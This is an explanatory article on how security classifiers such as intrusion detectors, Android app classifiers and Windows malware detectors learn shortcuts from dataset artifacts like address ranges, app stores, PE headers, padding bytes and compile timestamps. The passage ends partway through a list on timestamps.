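# Spurious correlations and shortcut artifacts learned by security classifiers

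## What is a shortcut in a security classifier?

A security classifier is a program that sorts files, apps or network connections into benign and malicious using a rule learned from labelled examples. Researchers have built such classifiers for Windows malware, Android apps and network attacks, and often report that they detect nearly all malicious samples. Sometimes the learned rule has little to do with malice. Suppose an intrusion detector, which watches traffic for attacks, is trained on recordings in which most of the attacks came from one part of the network. The detector may learn that part's range of IP addresses and nothing about attacks. It will then score well on the recordings, but miss an attacker who connects from elsewhere and raise alarms about harmless users inside the range. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) gives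 this example and describes ten common mistakes in security research that relies on machine learning.

### Training and testing a detector

A security classifier is trained on examples labeled "benign" or "malicious". Software converts each example into a list of numbers or yes/no entries, called features, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Before training, researchers usually set aside a random portion of the examples as a test set, and the published score is the finished model's score on that set.

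The available features depend on the object being classified. A Windows program normally comes as a PE (Portable Executable) file, with headers, sections and code. The headers include a compilation date and the sizes of the sections, and a table lists the system functions that the program imports. An Android app is an archive containing compiled code, images, the developer's signing certificate and a manifest that declares the permissions the app requests. A network flow record summarises the packets of one connection. It gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and sometimes header values such as the TTL (time to live), a counter that the sending system sets and each network hop reduces by one. Some models take the raw bytes as input instead of hand-picked features.

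A good deal of this information describes how somebody built, packaged or delivered the object. Much less of it describes what the object does.

Nearly every evaluation uses recall, the false-positive rate and F1. Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision and F1 depend heavily on how rare malicious items are. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If there are a hundred benign items for each malicious one, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 malicious items it catches.

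### Artifact, spurious correlation, shortcut

An artifact is a trace of how somebody collected, generated or processed a dataset, and is unrelated to the behaviour the detector should find. In the opening case, the artifact is the address range. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not in the real-world task, such as the one between the address range and the label "attack". A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation, such as "flag everything from this range". It works on the dataset but fails where the correlation does not hold.

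The data can contain a spurious correlation without the model using it, so it helps to write the condition on the data separately. Let Y be the label and A some attribute of the example. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers, start from the inequality

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), measured in the training data.

An attribute is correlated with a label when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label from its base rate. This condition alone can't identify spurious correlations, because every useful feature also meets it. In a finite dataset, nearly every useless feature meets it slightly too, which is why Ravuru and Srivastava add significance tests and a minimum strength of association. A correlation is spurious if it also disappears where the detector is deployed. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes both conditions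 by defining a spurious correlation as one that holds between the attribute and the label in the training data but not in the test data.

A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of the two conditions. The recordings hold 10,000 connections, including 1,000 attacks, and the detector's only rule is to flag every connection that uses the address range. After deployment, attackers use the range no more often than anyone else.

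| | In the recordings | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks from the range | 900 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Benign connections from the range | 90 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Probability of attack, given the range | 91% | 10% |
| Base rate of attacks | 10% | 10% |
| Recall of the rule | 90% | 1% |
| False-positive rate of the rule | 1% | 1% |
| F1 of the rule | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The false-positive rate stays where it was, so an operator who watches only false alarms would notice nothing.

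Yang and colleagues also show where in the calculation the damage occurs. They split an input x into core features, which belong to the label itself and stay stable, and attributes a, which may not. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, and the last is the base rate. The middle factor measures how much the attribute adds once the core features are known. A spurious correlation makes this factor much larger than 1 in training, but it equals 1 in the test data. In the table, which has essentially no core features, the factor is 0.90 / 0.099, or about 9, in the recordings, and it raises a 10% base rate to 91%. After deployment the factor is 0.01 / 0.01, or 1, but a model that has learned the factor from the recordings still multiplies by about 9.

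A correlation in a dataset does not show that a given model has learned it. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten surface patterns that went with particular labels in a standard dataset of sentence pairs, used a language model to remove the patterns without changing the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's predictions changed. They could confirm that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and that RoBERTa, a closely related network trained on the same data, relied on six. A list of suspicious correlations in a malware dataset therefore shows which shortcuts a detector could learn, and a separate test is needed to establish whether a particular detector uses them.

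Security research focuses mostly on artifacts, but a shortcut can also arise without one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass under them and fail on a cow at the beach. That correlation exists because cows do mostly stand on grass, not because the photographs were processed badly. For the same reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the wider word "confounder" instead of "artifact" for the features in its experiments.

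### Why a random split does not reveal a shortcut

The address rule would pass the standard test. If the team shuffles its recordings and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, about 90% of the attacks in that fifth will also come from the range, because both parts are drawn from the same recordings. The rule therefore still gets its F1 of 0.90 on examples the model has never seen. A random split does catch memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples will do poorly on new ones.

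Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on these pictures easily classified new ones with the same layout. When the stars and moons moved to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and more pictures with the same layout would not help distinguish them.

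Geirhos and colleagues generalise this into a sequence of filters. Many rules fit the training data. Some of them also fit in-distribution test data, which is drawn the same way, and this smaller group contains both the shortcuts and the rule the designers wanted. Only out-of-distribution data, which is drawn differently, can separate the two, and only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut depends on. For example, the pixel-counting rule would fail on pictures with stars and moons of random sizes, but the position rule would still work.

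Repeating the split with other shuffles therefore does not help. Neither does collecting ten times as many recordings from the same network, because that only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading 91%.

### When is a predictive feature legitimate?

So far we have assumed that somebody knows which rule is right. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though no one will argue that a classifier should tell stars from moons by their position. In security, people do disagree about the intended rule. One debatable case is whether a classifier should use the store an app came from.

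Suppose a team must choose a few hundred apps a week for manual inspection, and malware is ten times as common in one app store as in another. The team should take the store into account because it is easy to observe and helps predict risk, just as a patient's age does before any examination.

But the store says nothing about what the app does. A detector that leans on it can give two verdicts on two copies of the same file, and it penalises every honest developer who publishes in the wrong place. Worse, the attacker has some say in where the malware appears, so malware that slips into the trusted store gets the benefit of the store's reputation. If the detector's makers claim that it recognises malicious behaviour, then a high score earned from the store is evidence for a different claim. (This does happen: in one Android detector that Arp and colleagues trained, the address play.google.com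 was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign.)

Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another. Their rule is to define the system's objective in advance and then check whether the learned correlations comply with it. For a robust malware detector, they say, the learned features should relate to malicious activity. Under this rule, the store is acceptable in the triage tool but a shortcut in the behaviour detector. The objective should be defined first because a team that starts with the learned features can nearly always think of an objective that would justify them.

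However, this rule does not settle every case. Even for triage, the store is a fair prior only if the model has learned how strongly it actually predicts malware. If all the malware in a dataset comes from one store and all the benign apps come from another, the model learns that every app from the first store is malicious, which is not true of any real store. The store is still a legitimate feature for triage, but its learned weight is an artifact of sampling. For the behaviour detector, someone has to define what "related to malicious activity" covers. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning.

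Researchers define spurious correlations differently, and the difference matters for this kind of feature. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) call a correlation spurious if the model gives weight to a feature that experts know to be useless, such as the empty space a compiler leaves in a program. Yang and colleagues' definition depends on whether the correlation holds in new data. If malware stays concentrated in one store for years, a behaviour detector's reliance on the store is spurious from the start under the first definition, but not under the second while the concentration lasts.

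*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies encrypted network traffic, where a model cannot read the contents and has to rely on headers and timing. It treats a field as a likely shortcut if the field predicts the label strongly, has no causal or protocol-level link to the class, and behaves erratically across datasets. The paper also argues against deleting every suspect header field from every dataset, because the same field can be harmless or useful in another task. This seems the most workable of the three definitions, although someone still has to judge whether a field has a causal or protocol-level link to the class.

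A correlation can fail the expert's test and still do no harm for a while. In *Taking the Red Pill* (2023), a short magazine version of the earlier paper, Arp, Quiring and colleagues grant that a shortcut can be unproblematic in some cases and make a model fail completely in others. A classifier that relies on the address range might work for years on a network that never changes. The in-distribution score looks the same whether the shortcut is harmless or not.

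### How often it turned up in published research

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published between 2011 and 2020 at the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware and intrusion detection to game bots. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements in the presence of a third. They found spurious correlations in 6 of the 30 papers (20%) and recorded them as partly present in 1 more, whose authors had dealt with some of the effect. The reviewers could not tell from the text of 2 papers whether the problem was present, and they recorded it as absent in the other 21.

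The 20% figure is historical and probably an underestimate for the papers it covers. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, counting a problem only when the paper, its data or its code made it clear. Sampling bias, which they found at least partly present in 90% of the papers, is often visible in a dataset's description, but finding a shortcut requires examining what the model has learned. The reviewers marked a paper "unclear" if it made no attempt to explain its model's decisions. They also chose the 30 papers as representative examples of prominent machine-learning work rather than sampling them at random, so the percentage cannot be applied directly to the whole field.

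More recently, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on large language models and security from 2023 and 2024 security and software engineering conferences. They found spurious correlations present in 4 papers and partly present in 1, and judged them likely in another 17, for which they had no explicit evidence. Those 22 papers make up 31% of the total, and 2 of them discussed the problem. The older review covered a different literature and had no "likely" category, so the two reviews' figures can't be read as a trend.

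## Why do security datasets contain so many shortcuts?

People who build malware or intrusion datasets can rarely collect malicious and harmless samples in the same way. They get the two from different places, sometimes years apart, or stage the attacks themselves in a laboratory. Each class then carries traces of its origin, and those traces predict the label.

### Two classes from two places

Arp and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious correlation can enter a dataset. Sampling bias occurs when the collected examples don't match the real-world distribution, as when the benign Android apps come mostly from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. In confounding, a third factor correlates with the label and also affects the features. Statisticians can correct sampling bias if they know how likely each example was to enter the dataset, but security researchers rarely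 know this probability or have a way to estimate it.

Network researchers sometimes combine data from different sources on purpose. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets and the data used in 45 recent papers. A fair number of the groups behind those papers had recorded only the attacks and taken their benign traffic from public archives.

Differences in recording can show up in fields unrelated to the traffic. CIC-DoH is a dataset of DNS lookups sent over HTTPS, some of them by tools that smuggle data out of a network. In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, Yan, Lang and Li (2026) found that one field gives the link layer as "eth" for the benign traffic and "sll" for the malicious traffic. Linux writes "sll", a pseudo-protocol, in one of its capture modes, so the field describes how the traffic was recorded.

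In a hypothetical training set, 95% of the benign files and 3% of the malicious files carry a marker of their source, such as a line that one download site adds to every installer. On this data, the rule "no marker means malware" has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A company then installs a detector that uses this rule, but its staff download nearly everything through that site, including malware, so 95% of both classes carry the marker. The rule now flags 5% of the malware and 5% of the benign files, which is no better than flagging one file in twenty at random.

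Collection dates create shortcuts in the same way. If the benign programs date from 2015 and the malware from 2019, any compiler version or library that came into use between those years separates the classes. In network data the gap can be as short as a week. UKM-IDS20, one of the datasets in the survey, has an attack-free first week and all its attacks in the second. Another dataset, VHS-22, merges traffic from between 2004 and 2022, replayed with the timestamps reset to 1 January 2022. This removes the original dates, but the older traffic still comes from old programs and protocols.

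### Few machines, many packets

Mixing would matter less if researchers could record attacks and ordinary use on the same working network and publish the result, but privacy concerns usually prevent this. Real traffic contains addresses and the contents of people's communications, and stripping them out removes data that some detectors need. Real traffic also arrives without labels, and the traffic assumed to be benign may include undetected attacks.

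So most teams build a testbed, a small network on which scripts imitate office workers and attackers. Goldschmidt and Chudá call this traffic emulated, meaning that real packets cross a real or virtual network, but only to be recorded. In their survey of datasets published up to 2023, only 17% have purely real benign traffic. On every measure in the table, the newer datasets are less like a working network than the older ones.

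| Share of datasets with | All 89 | Published since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign traffic at least partly emulated | 79% | 84% |
| Attacks at least partly emulated | 85% | 90% |
| Some real attacks | 19% | 13.7% |
| A network of under 100 hosts | 60% | 72.5% |

Some intrusion datasets come from very small networks. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) audited seven widely cited ones in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. CIC-IDS2017 has 14 hosts, and Bot-IoT has 10. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset in recent papers.

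A second invented example shows what this does to the statistics. A laboratory has five attack hosts and five benign hosts, and a model reads 4,480 bits (560 bytes) of every packet. For each host, a fair coin decided each of those bits once, independently of all the others, and the host repeats the same pattern in every packet it sends. No bit has anything to do with attacking. A given bit separates the groups perfectly if all five attack hosts have a 1 and all five benign hosts have a 0, or the reverse. The probability of that is

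2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512.

Since 4,480 / 512 = 8.75, we should expect about nine irrelevant bits to separate attack traffic from benign traffic perfectly. The chance that none does is about 1 in 6,400.

Recording for another month would not help, because a million more packets from the same ten hosts would repeat the same ten patterns. The effective sample size is the number of hosts. With ten hosts on each side, the expected number of perfect bits would fall below 0.01. Because every host also has packets in the test set, the nine bits classify that set perfectly. When an eleventh machine starts attacking, each bit has only a 50% chance of classifying it correctly.

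The figure of nine is not a prediction for any actual dataset, because many real header bits change with every packet and many others are the same on all machines. Laboratories can also produce more shortcuts than the example. Suppose the five attack hosts are copies of one virtual machine and share all 4,480 bits. A bit then separates the groups whenever all five benign hosts have the opposite value, which has a probability of 1/32, so the expected number of separating bits rises to 140. Attack and benign machines also differ systematically. Attack machines often run Kali Linux, a system that comes with attack tools, and the operating system and the position in the testbed both affect header values such as the TTL.

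Two experiments suggest that many recorded packets add little. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network for sequences on 1% of CIC-DoH and got an F1 of about 93%. *Castles Built on Sand* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) reports negligible losses from training on 1%, or even 0.1%, of datasets with millions of records. Neither result proves that the remaining data came from too few hosts. Yan and colleagues point out that network traffic is repetitive anyway, because protocols send streams of near-identical acknowledgements and people repeatedly visit the same pages.

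Some teams produce a testbed's benign traffic with a traffic generator, a program built for testing network performance. Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that such traffic is monotonous enough to make attacks look easier to detect than they are. Benign traffic can also be scarce, as in the 2023 dataset TII-SSRC-23, where only 1,300 of 8.7 million flows are benign.

### Why nobody notices

Somebody would notice if every cat in a photo collection had a green border. Most people can also label a photo of a cat, so image researchers can hire crowds to label their data. But Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts struggle to tell whether a network record is malicious, and that detection tools can contradict one another about the same record.

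Most researchers never look at the packets. They download a table of flow statistics, which omits the details of the attack. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets and, with a few exceptions, found no evidence that anyone had examined the raw recordings. Their own audit shows how much work that takes. For each of more than 65 attack classes, they grouped flows with nearly the same byte counts and destination port, found an example from each group in the raw recording, and worked through a list of questions, such as whether the label fits and whether the attack actually ran. They found attacks that the testbed had launched against closed ports, and many cases in which a single feature unrelated to the attack's mechanism gave perfect accuracy.

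Manual inspection can reveal shortcuts when people can read the data. Arp and colleagues read a random sample from a source code dataset used to train vulnerability detectors and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. A full count supported this, as 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in code without a vulnerability.

A large number of features makes inspection even harder. An Android dataset that D'hooge and colleagues tested has 9,503 features from static analysis (analysis of an app's files without running it), and the publishers did not name them. The five best features, including F50, each separate malware from benign apps fairly well, but the table doesn't show whether F50 is a dangerous permission or a trace of the collection process. More features also mean more accidental matches with the labels. In the ten-host example, the expected number of perfect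 separators would fall from nine to 0.16 if the model read only 80 bits.

### Why training settles on the simple cue

The availability of shortcuts does not fully explain why detectors learn them. A detector could ignore them and learn from behaviour, which also predicts the label in a good dataset.

Decision trees put strong artifacts at the top because, at each step, the usual algorithm picks the single feature and threshold that best separate the remaining examples. D'hooge and colleagues tested how well one such step separates malicious from benign examples in 17 security datasets. They allowed one comparison per feature ("is this value above 501?") and then averaged the answers. They scored the result by AUROC, the probability that a random malicious example ranks above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On USB-IDS-1, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks,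 one comparison on one feature reached 0.999. On CIC-MalMem2022, which holds measurements from the memory of infected and clean computers, five different features each reached at least 0.987. CTU-13 and CIDDS-001 were clear exceptions, where the method did no better than guessing after the researchers had removed fields such as addresses.

A simple rule can be valid, since a flood of packets really is a sign of a flooding attack. D'hooge and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data. Their evidence is that the averaged rules reached 0.999 on the distributed denial-of-service attacks in a corrected CIC-IDS2017 but only 0.84 on a pool that added similar attacks from two later datasets. The researchers had also removed suspect features from the pooled version, so variety may not explain the whole drop.

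Experiments show that neural networks also tend to rely on simple features, although they do not choose features one at a time. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test with images made of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, each of which indicated the label. The photograph alone was enough for 95.4% accuracy, but networks trained on the combined images used only the digit, and swapping the photographs between images made no difference to their answers. In another test, on artificial data, the network relied on a single simple feature even though 249 complex ones were just as predictive.

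Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a matter of description length. Imagine sending somebody the labels of a training set in as few bits as possible. You first send a rule and then whatever the rule leaves uncertain:

total cost = bits for the rule + bits for the labels, given the rule.

A complex rule is a better choice than a simple one only when it saves more bits on the labels than the extra bits needed to describe it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half the files are malware and the marker rule from the first example leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label. A rule about behaviour leaves 0.10 bits but takes 14,000 more bits to describe. It saves 0.14 bits per file, so its total description is shorter only above 100,000 files.

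The ten-host laboratory is worse off because its nine bits leave no uncertainty for a more complex rule to remove. According to this account, extra packets will therefore never make the learner switch. More data helps only against imperfect shortcuts. Kasetty and colleagues also predict an opposite case, in which a small dataset protects the learner because an unreliable cue is too complex to be worth describing. They found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly artificial benchmark.

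Researchers still disagree about why neural networks prefer simple rules. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) attributes the preference to the fact that far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. Others attribute it to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights during training, or to the network's architecture. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts a challenge to both of these explanations: networks with random weights already favour simple functions before training because of their activation functions. The proofs cover small cases, such as the networks with one hidden layer that Morwani, Batra and colleagues studied in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). They also remarked that earlier experiments had used partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a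 "feature". *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, despite the preference for simple rules, complex features can keep their predictive power inside a trained network, and cites work that recovered them by retraining only the last layer.

All of this evidence comes from theory, artificial data and images. The evidence from security data is weaker. Yan and colleagues found that LUCID, a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks, had an F1 of 94.89% when it could use relative time, TCP window size and the list of protocols, all of which contained artifacts. When they perturbed or removed those features, the F1 fell below 50%. This is good evidence that LUCID relied on those features, but not that it did so because they were simple. Showing that would require giving a detector files that contain both an artifact and an equally predictive sign of malicious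 behaviour, then checking which one it used, as in the digit-and-photograph test. The detector would probably use the artifact, since a fixed window size is about as simple as a feature can be.

### What is peculiar to security

Image and text datasets have shortcuts too, as the cows on grass and the sentence-pair patterns showed, and the preference for simple cues is not specific to malware. In experiments on photographs of faces, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* found that networks used ethnicity as a cue more readily than age when both predicted the label equally well. Labelling errors also occur outside security datasets. Flood and colleagues mention some in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

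Dataset design matters more in security than in image recognition. Flood and colleagues note that CIFAR-10's choice of frogs over turtles is largely arbitrary and does little harm. But the builder of an intrusion dataset has to decide how to configure the network, launch the attacks and imitate ordinary users, and each decision affects the features of every example in a class. Labels are also less stable than in image datasets, since analysts may later reclassify a file or a connection, and many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus products, which make mistakes. Attackers also adapt, and can deliberately break a correlation.

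The one direct comparison comes from Flood and colleagues, who turned their audit into automatic measures of problems such as repetitive traffic and single features that give away the label, then applied them to both intrusion datasets and general anomaly detection datasets. The general datasets scored far better, which suggests that the problems are not simply typical of tabular data. The comparison did not cover malware files, and D’hooge and colleagues consider their three malware datasets too few to support conclusions as strong as those from their network results.

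## What do Windows malware detectors pick up from headers, compilers and timestamps?

Windows malware detectors often examine a program's file without running it. The file contains the program's instructions and many traces of the tools that built it. Those traces can distinguish malware from legitimate software when malware authors and software companies use different tools.

### A PE file from front to back

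A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and a linker joins the instructions, data and headers into a PE file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) turned 1.1 million such files into a public benchmark that many later studies use. The table lists the parts of a PE file roughly in order.

| Part | Contents | What it can reveal about the build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOS header and stub | A tiny MS-DOS program, kept for compatibility. Windows needs only two values from the header: the letters "MZ" and the position of the next header | Which linker supplied the stub |
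| Rich header | An undocumented, scrambled list of build tools | That Microsoft's linker made the file, and which version |
| COFF header | Processor type, number of sections, compile timestamp | When somebody built the file, if the date is true |
| Optional header | Starting point, memory sizes, linker version, checksum | The linker, and whether it calculated a checksum |
| Code section, usually named ".text" | Machine instructions | The compiler's habits, alongside the program's behaviour |
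| Slack bytes | Padding that rounds each section up to a fixed multiple | The linker's alignment setting |
| Overlay | Anything appended after the last section | An installer or packaging tool |
| Signature | The publisher's certificate and a signing date | Who released the file, and when |

The code section and the import table are most directly related to what the program does. Most other parts would look the same in harmless and malicious programs built with the same tools.

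Detectors still receive nearly all of this information. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version of the benchmark, which converts each file into 2,568 numbers. These numbers include every field of the DOS header, the entries of the Rich header, the compile timestamp and the gap between the signing date and the compile date.

### Microsoft against everyone else

Many early detectors used byte n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive bytes. The detector records which sequences occur in a file and gives each one a weight. Published accuracies were often 95% or better. But most researchers took their malware from public archives and their benign files from Windows installations, so nearly all the benign files came from Microsoft.

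Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Their training set had 175,875 malicious files and 269,431 benign ones, and all but 1,195 of the benign files came from Windows. Their precautions included testing on benign files from Windows 8, a version they had left out of the training set. They also obtained a second collection, which contained no Microsoft programs, from an antivirus company.

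With 6-byte sequences, the model trained on the Windows-based collection was 99.7% accurate on test files from the same kinds of source. Accuracy here gives malware and benign files equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. On the antivirus company's files, accuracy fell to 68.1%. If the model caught all the malware in that set, it wrongly flagged 64% of the benign files.

The selected features explain the drop. Several of the first byte sequences the model selected spelled fragments of "Microsoft Corporation", which appears in most programs supplied with Windows. Windows stores this text with two bytes per character, so a 6-byte sequence covers three characters, such as "Cor" or "rpo". About ten sequences were enough for 91% accuracy in cross-validation.

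Raff and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise Windows files and treat everything else as malware. Such a rule catches nearly all malware, and the model did detect 96.9% of the files in a separate malware archive. The rule should also flag harmless programs from other makers. The model flagged 39% of the benign files from the programming toolkits Cygwin and MinGW and 43% of those from a freeware site, even though these files were among the 1,195 benign non-Windows files in its training set, where a model should do well.

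Training on the company's files gave a better model, though not a very good one. Its accuracy was 94.5% on the company's test files and 87.3% on the Windows-based test set, and it detected only 81.1% of the malware in the separate archive. Excluding Microsoft's files removed one shortcut, but the remaining files still had a common source.

The Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool from the same period, probably had the same fault. It used seven features, including the image version in the optional header and the size of the debug data, and its benign training files came mostly from Windows. Anderson and Roth ran the finished tool on their own test set and found very high false-positive rates and low detection rates.

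The 2016 study raised the question of whether byte sequences could capture anything about code. In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas split each file into headers, imports, code and data and trained a separate model on each part. The code-only model did learn to detect malware, but what it learned overlapped heavily with the information in the headers and imports, so the code added little. A high score on the code section therefore doesn't show that a detector has learned anything about behaviour beyond what the headers would have provided.

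### Raw-byte networks and the file header

MalConv is a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input, without features chosen by its designers. To find out which bytes it used, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that compares a file with an empty baseline and divides the change in the network's output among the bytes. In the malicious program they used as an example, the COFF and optional headers together outweighed the other parts, although the code section also had a large share. Some bytes in the DOS header raised the malware score and others lowered it, even though Windows ignores nearly all of them.

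They then altered only the unused DOS header bytes, and 52 of 60 malicious programs escaped detection, so MalConv's output depends on bytes that have no effect on the program. The result is weaker evidence that MalConv learned a difference between the DOS headers of benign and malicious training files, because the attack searched for values that would lower the score, and those values may never have occurred in training.

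Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a deeper network. They trained it on up to 15.6 million files and calculated attributions for six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware. A checksum of zero and a missing signature both counted towards a malware classification. Malware analysts use both signs when designing features by hand. A large fraction of malware has a wrong checksum, although neither sign is malicious in itself.

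Coull and Gardner were puzzled at first that the Rich header was often the strongest evidence for a benign verdict, because its contents are scrambled and should look random to the network. They think the network detected whether the header was present from the position of a string that comes directly after it. Only Microsoft's linker writes a Rich header, and a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi. If this explanation is right, the network was using the choice of linker to classify files as malicious or benign.

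They present this as a success, since experts also use the linker version as a feature, but it may also cause legitimate Delphi programs to be flagged. The correlation exists outside one dataset, but it reflects which tools are popular among malware authors, who can switch tools whenever they like. Like the app store in the Android example, the linker is a reasonable clue for triage but a shortcut in a detector meant to recognise behaviour.

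Some of these header signals did last. Coull and Gardner trained one version of the network on files from July to November 2016, and it had an F1 of 0.943 on files from the summer of 2018. For malware, the strongest responses in this version's first layer were concentrated in the headers. A version trained on more files, with stronger measures against overfitting, had responses spread through the file and scored only 0.869 on the 2018 files. However, the training and test files came from the same commercial feeds, and the two versions differed in several other ways.

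Coull and Gardner attribute the contrast with MalConv to their network's depth and the amount of training data. But the two teams also explained different files and used different attribution methods, so a fair comparison required applying the same procedure to both networks.

### Slack bytes in 420 programs

In 2025, Perasso and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on parts of the file that they considered irrelevant. They tested MalConv and BBDNN, their name for Coull and Gardner's design, using versions that other researchers had trained on EMBER. The test set had 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types ranging from ransomware to keyloggers, and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

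For each file, they calculated integrated gradients for every byte, squared the values and added them up within each region. Dividing by the total for the whole file gives the region's share:

share of region R = (sum of squared attributions in R) / (sum of squared attributions in the file).

They averaged the shares over the files in each class. Malware often has a renamed or missing ".text" section, so they counted the first section marked as executable as the code. Their score for a network is the code's share minus the combined shares of the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay. The last column below shows this difference for each row of their results.

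| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay | Code minus the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | Benign | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.23 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.35 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.05 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.41 |

Perasso and colleagues report overall scores of 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, and conclude that both networks rely mostly on code but also substantially on empty space. The published shares give 0.23 for BBDNN, and the paper does not explain the difference. The averages obscure the result for benign files, where BBDNN gave the padding between sections almost as much weight as the code.

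That result may be due as much to Windows 11 as to the networks. The benign files come from one manufacturer and probably have similar build settings. Raff and colleagues found the same weakness in n-gram research, but here it affects the test files rather than the training data. If Microsoft's linker rounded the sections of its system files up to multiples of 4,096 bytes, while most of the malware used multiples of 512, a benign section could end with up to 4,095 bytes of padding and most malicious ones with at most 511. The benign files would then have larger slack shares even if the network treated every padding byte the same.

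Region size affects every share in the table, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If slack bytes made up a quarter of the input, evenly spread attribution would give them a share of 0.25. The paper does not report region sizes, so we can't tell whether their share of 0.26 is high. The DOS header's share of 0.05 is more suspicious than it looks, because the header and stub take up perhaps 200 bytes, or about 0.02% of a 1 MB input. Their share is around 250 times what an even spread would give.

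The networks also read only the beginning of each file, up to 1 MB for MalConv and 100 KB for BBDNN. Most of the samples were longer than 1 MB, and the overlay comes at the end. The overlay's share of zero therefore mostly means that the networks never received those bytes, and it isn't evidence that they would have ignored them.

Some of the attribution to slack may also reflect the difference between a zero and no byte at all. Slack usually consists of zeros, whereas the baseline, an empty file, consists entirely of a special padding symbol that stands for "no byte here". Demetrio and colleagues had found that MalConv rates a file full of zeros as malware with 20% confidence and an empty file with none. Squaring the attributions also removes their sign, so the table does not show whether slack pushed a file towards the benign or the malicious verdict.

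The four regions don't cover the whole file. If they don't overlap, between 31% and 33% of the squared attribution on malware fell outside them, in areas that would include the COFF and optional headers that Demetrio and colleagues had singled out. Slack can also be meaningful, because malware authors can hide code in it. The study gives good reason to suspect that both networks respond to padding, but Perasso and colleagues did not alter any files to test whether padding changes the networks' verdicts.

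### Compile timestamps in EMBER2024

The compile timestamp looks like more useful evidence than padding. It is supposed to record the build time in seconds since the start of 1970, but the linker doesn't have to write the true time, and anybody can change it afterwards. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the timestamps of about 2.9 million Windows programs in EMBER2024 with the dates each file was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

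The median gap was 204 days for benign files and 3,157 days, or more than eight years, for malicious ones. A long gap does not prove that a timestamp is false, since a program can exist for years before anybody submits it. Raff and Kapoor therefore wrote a stricter rule. They called a timestamp "obviously bad" if it met at least one of these conditions:

- it was zero;
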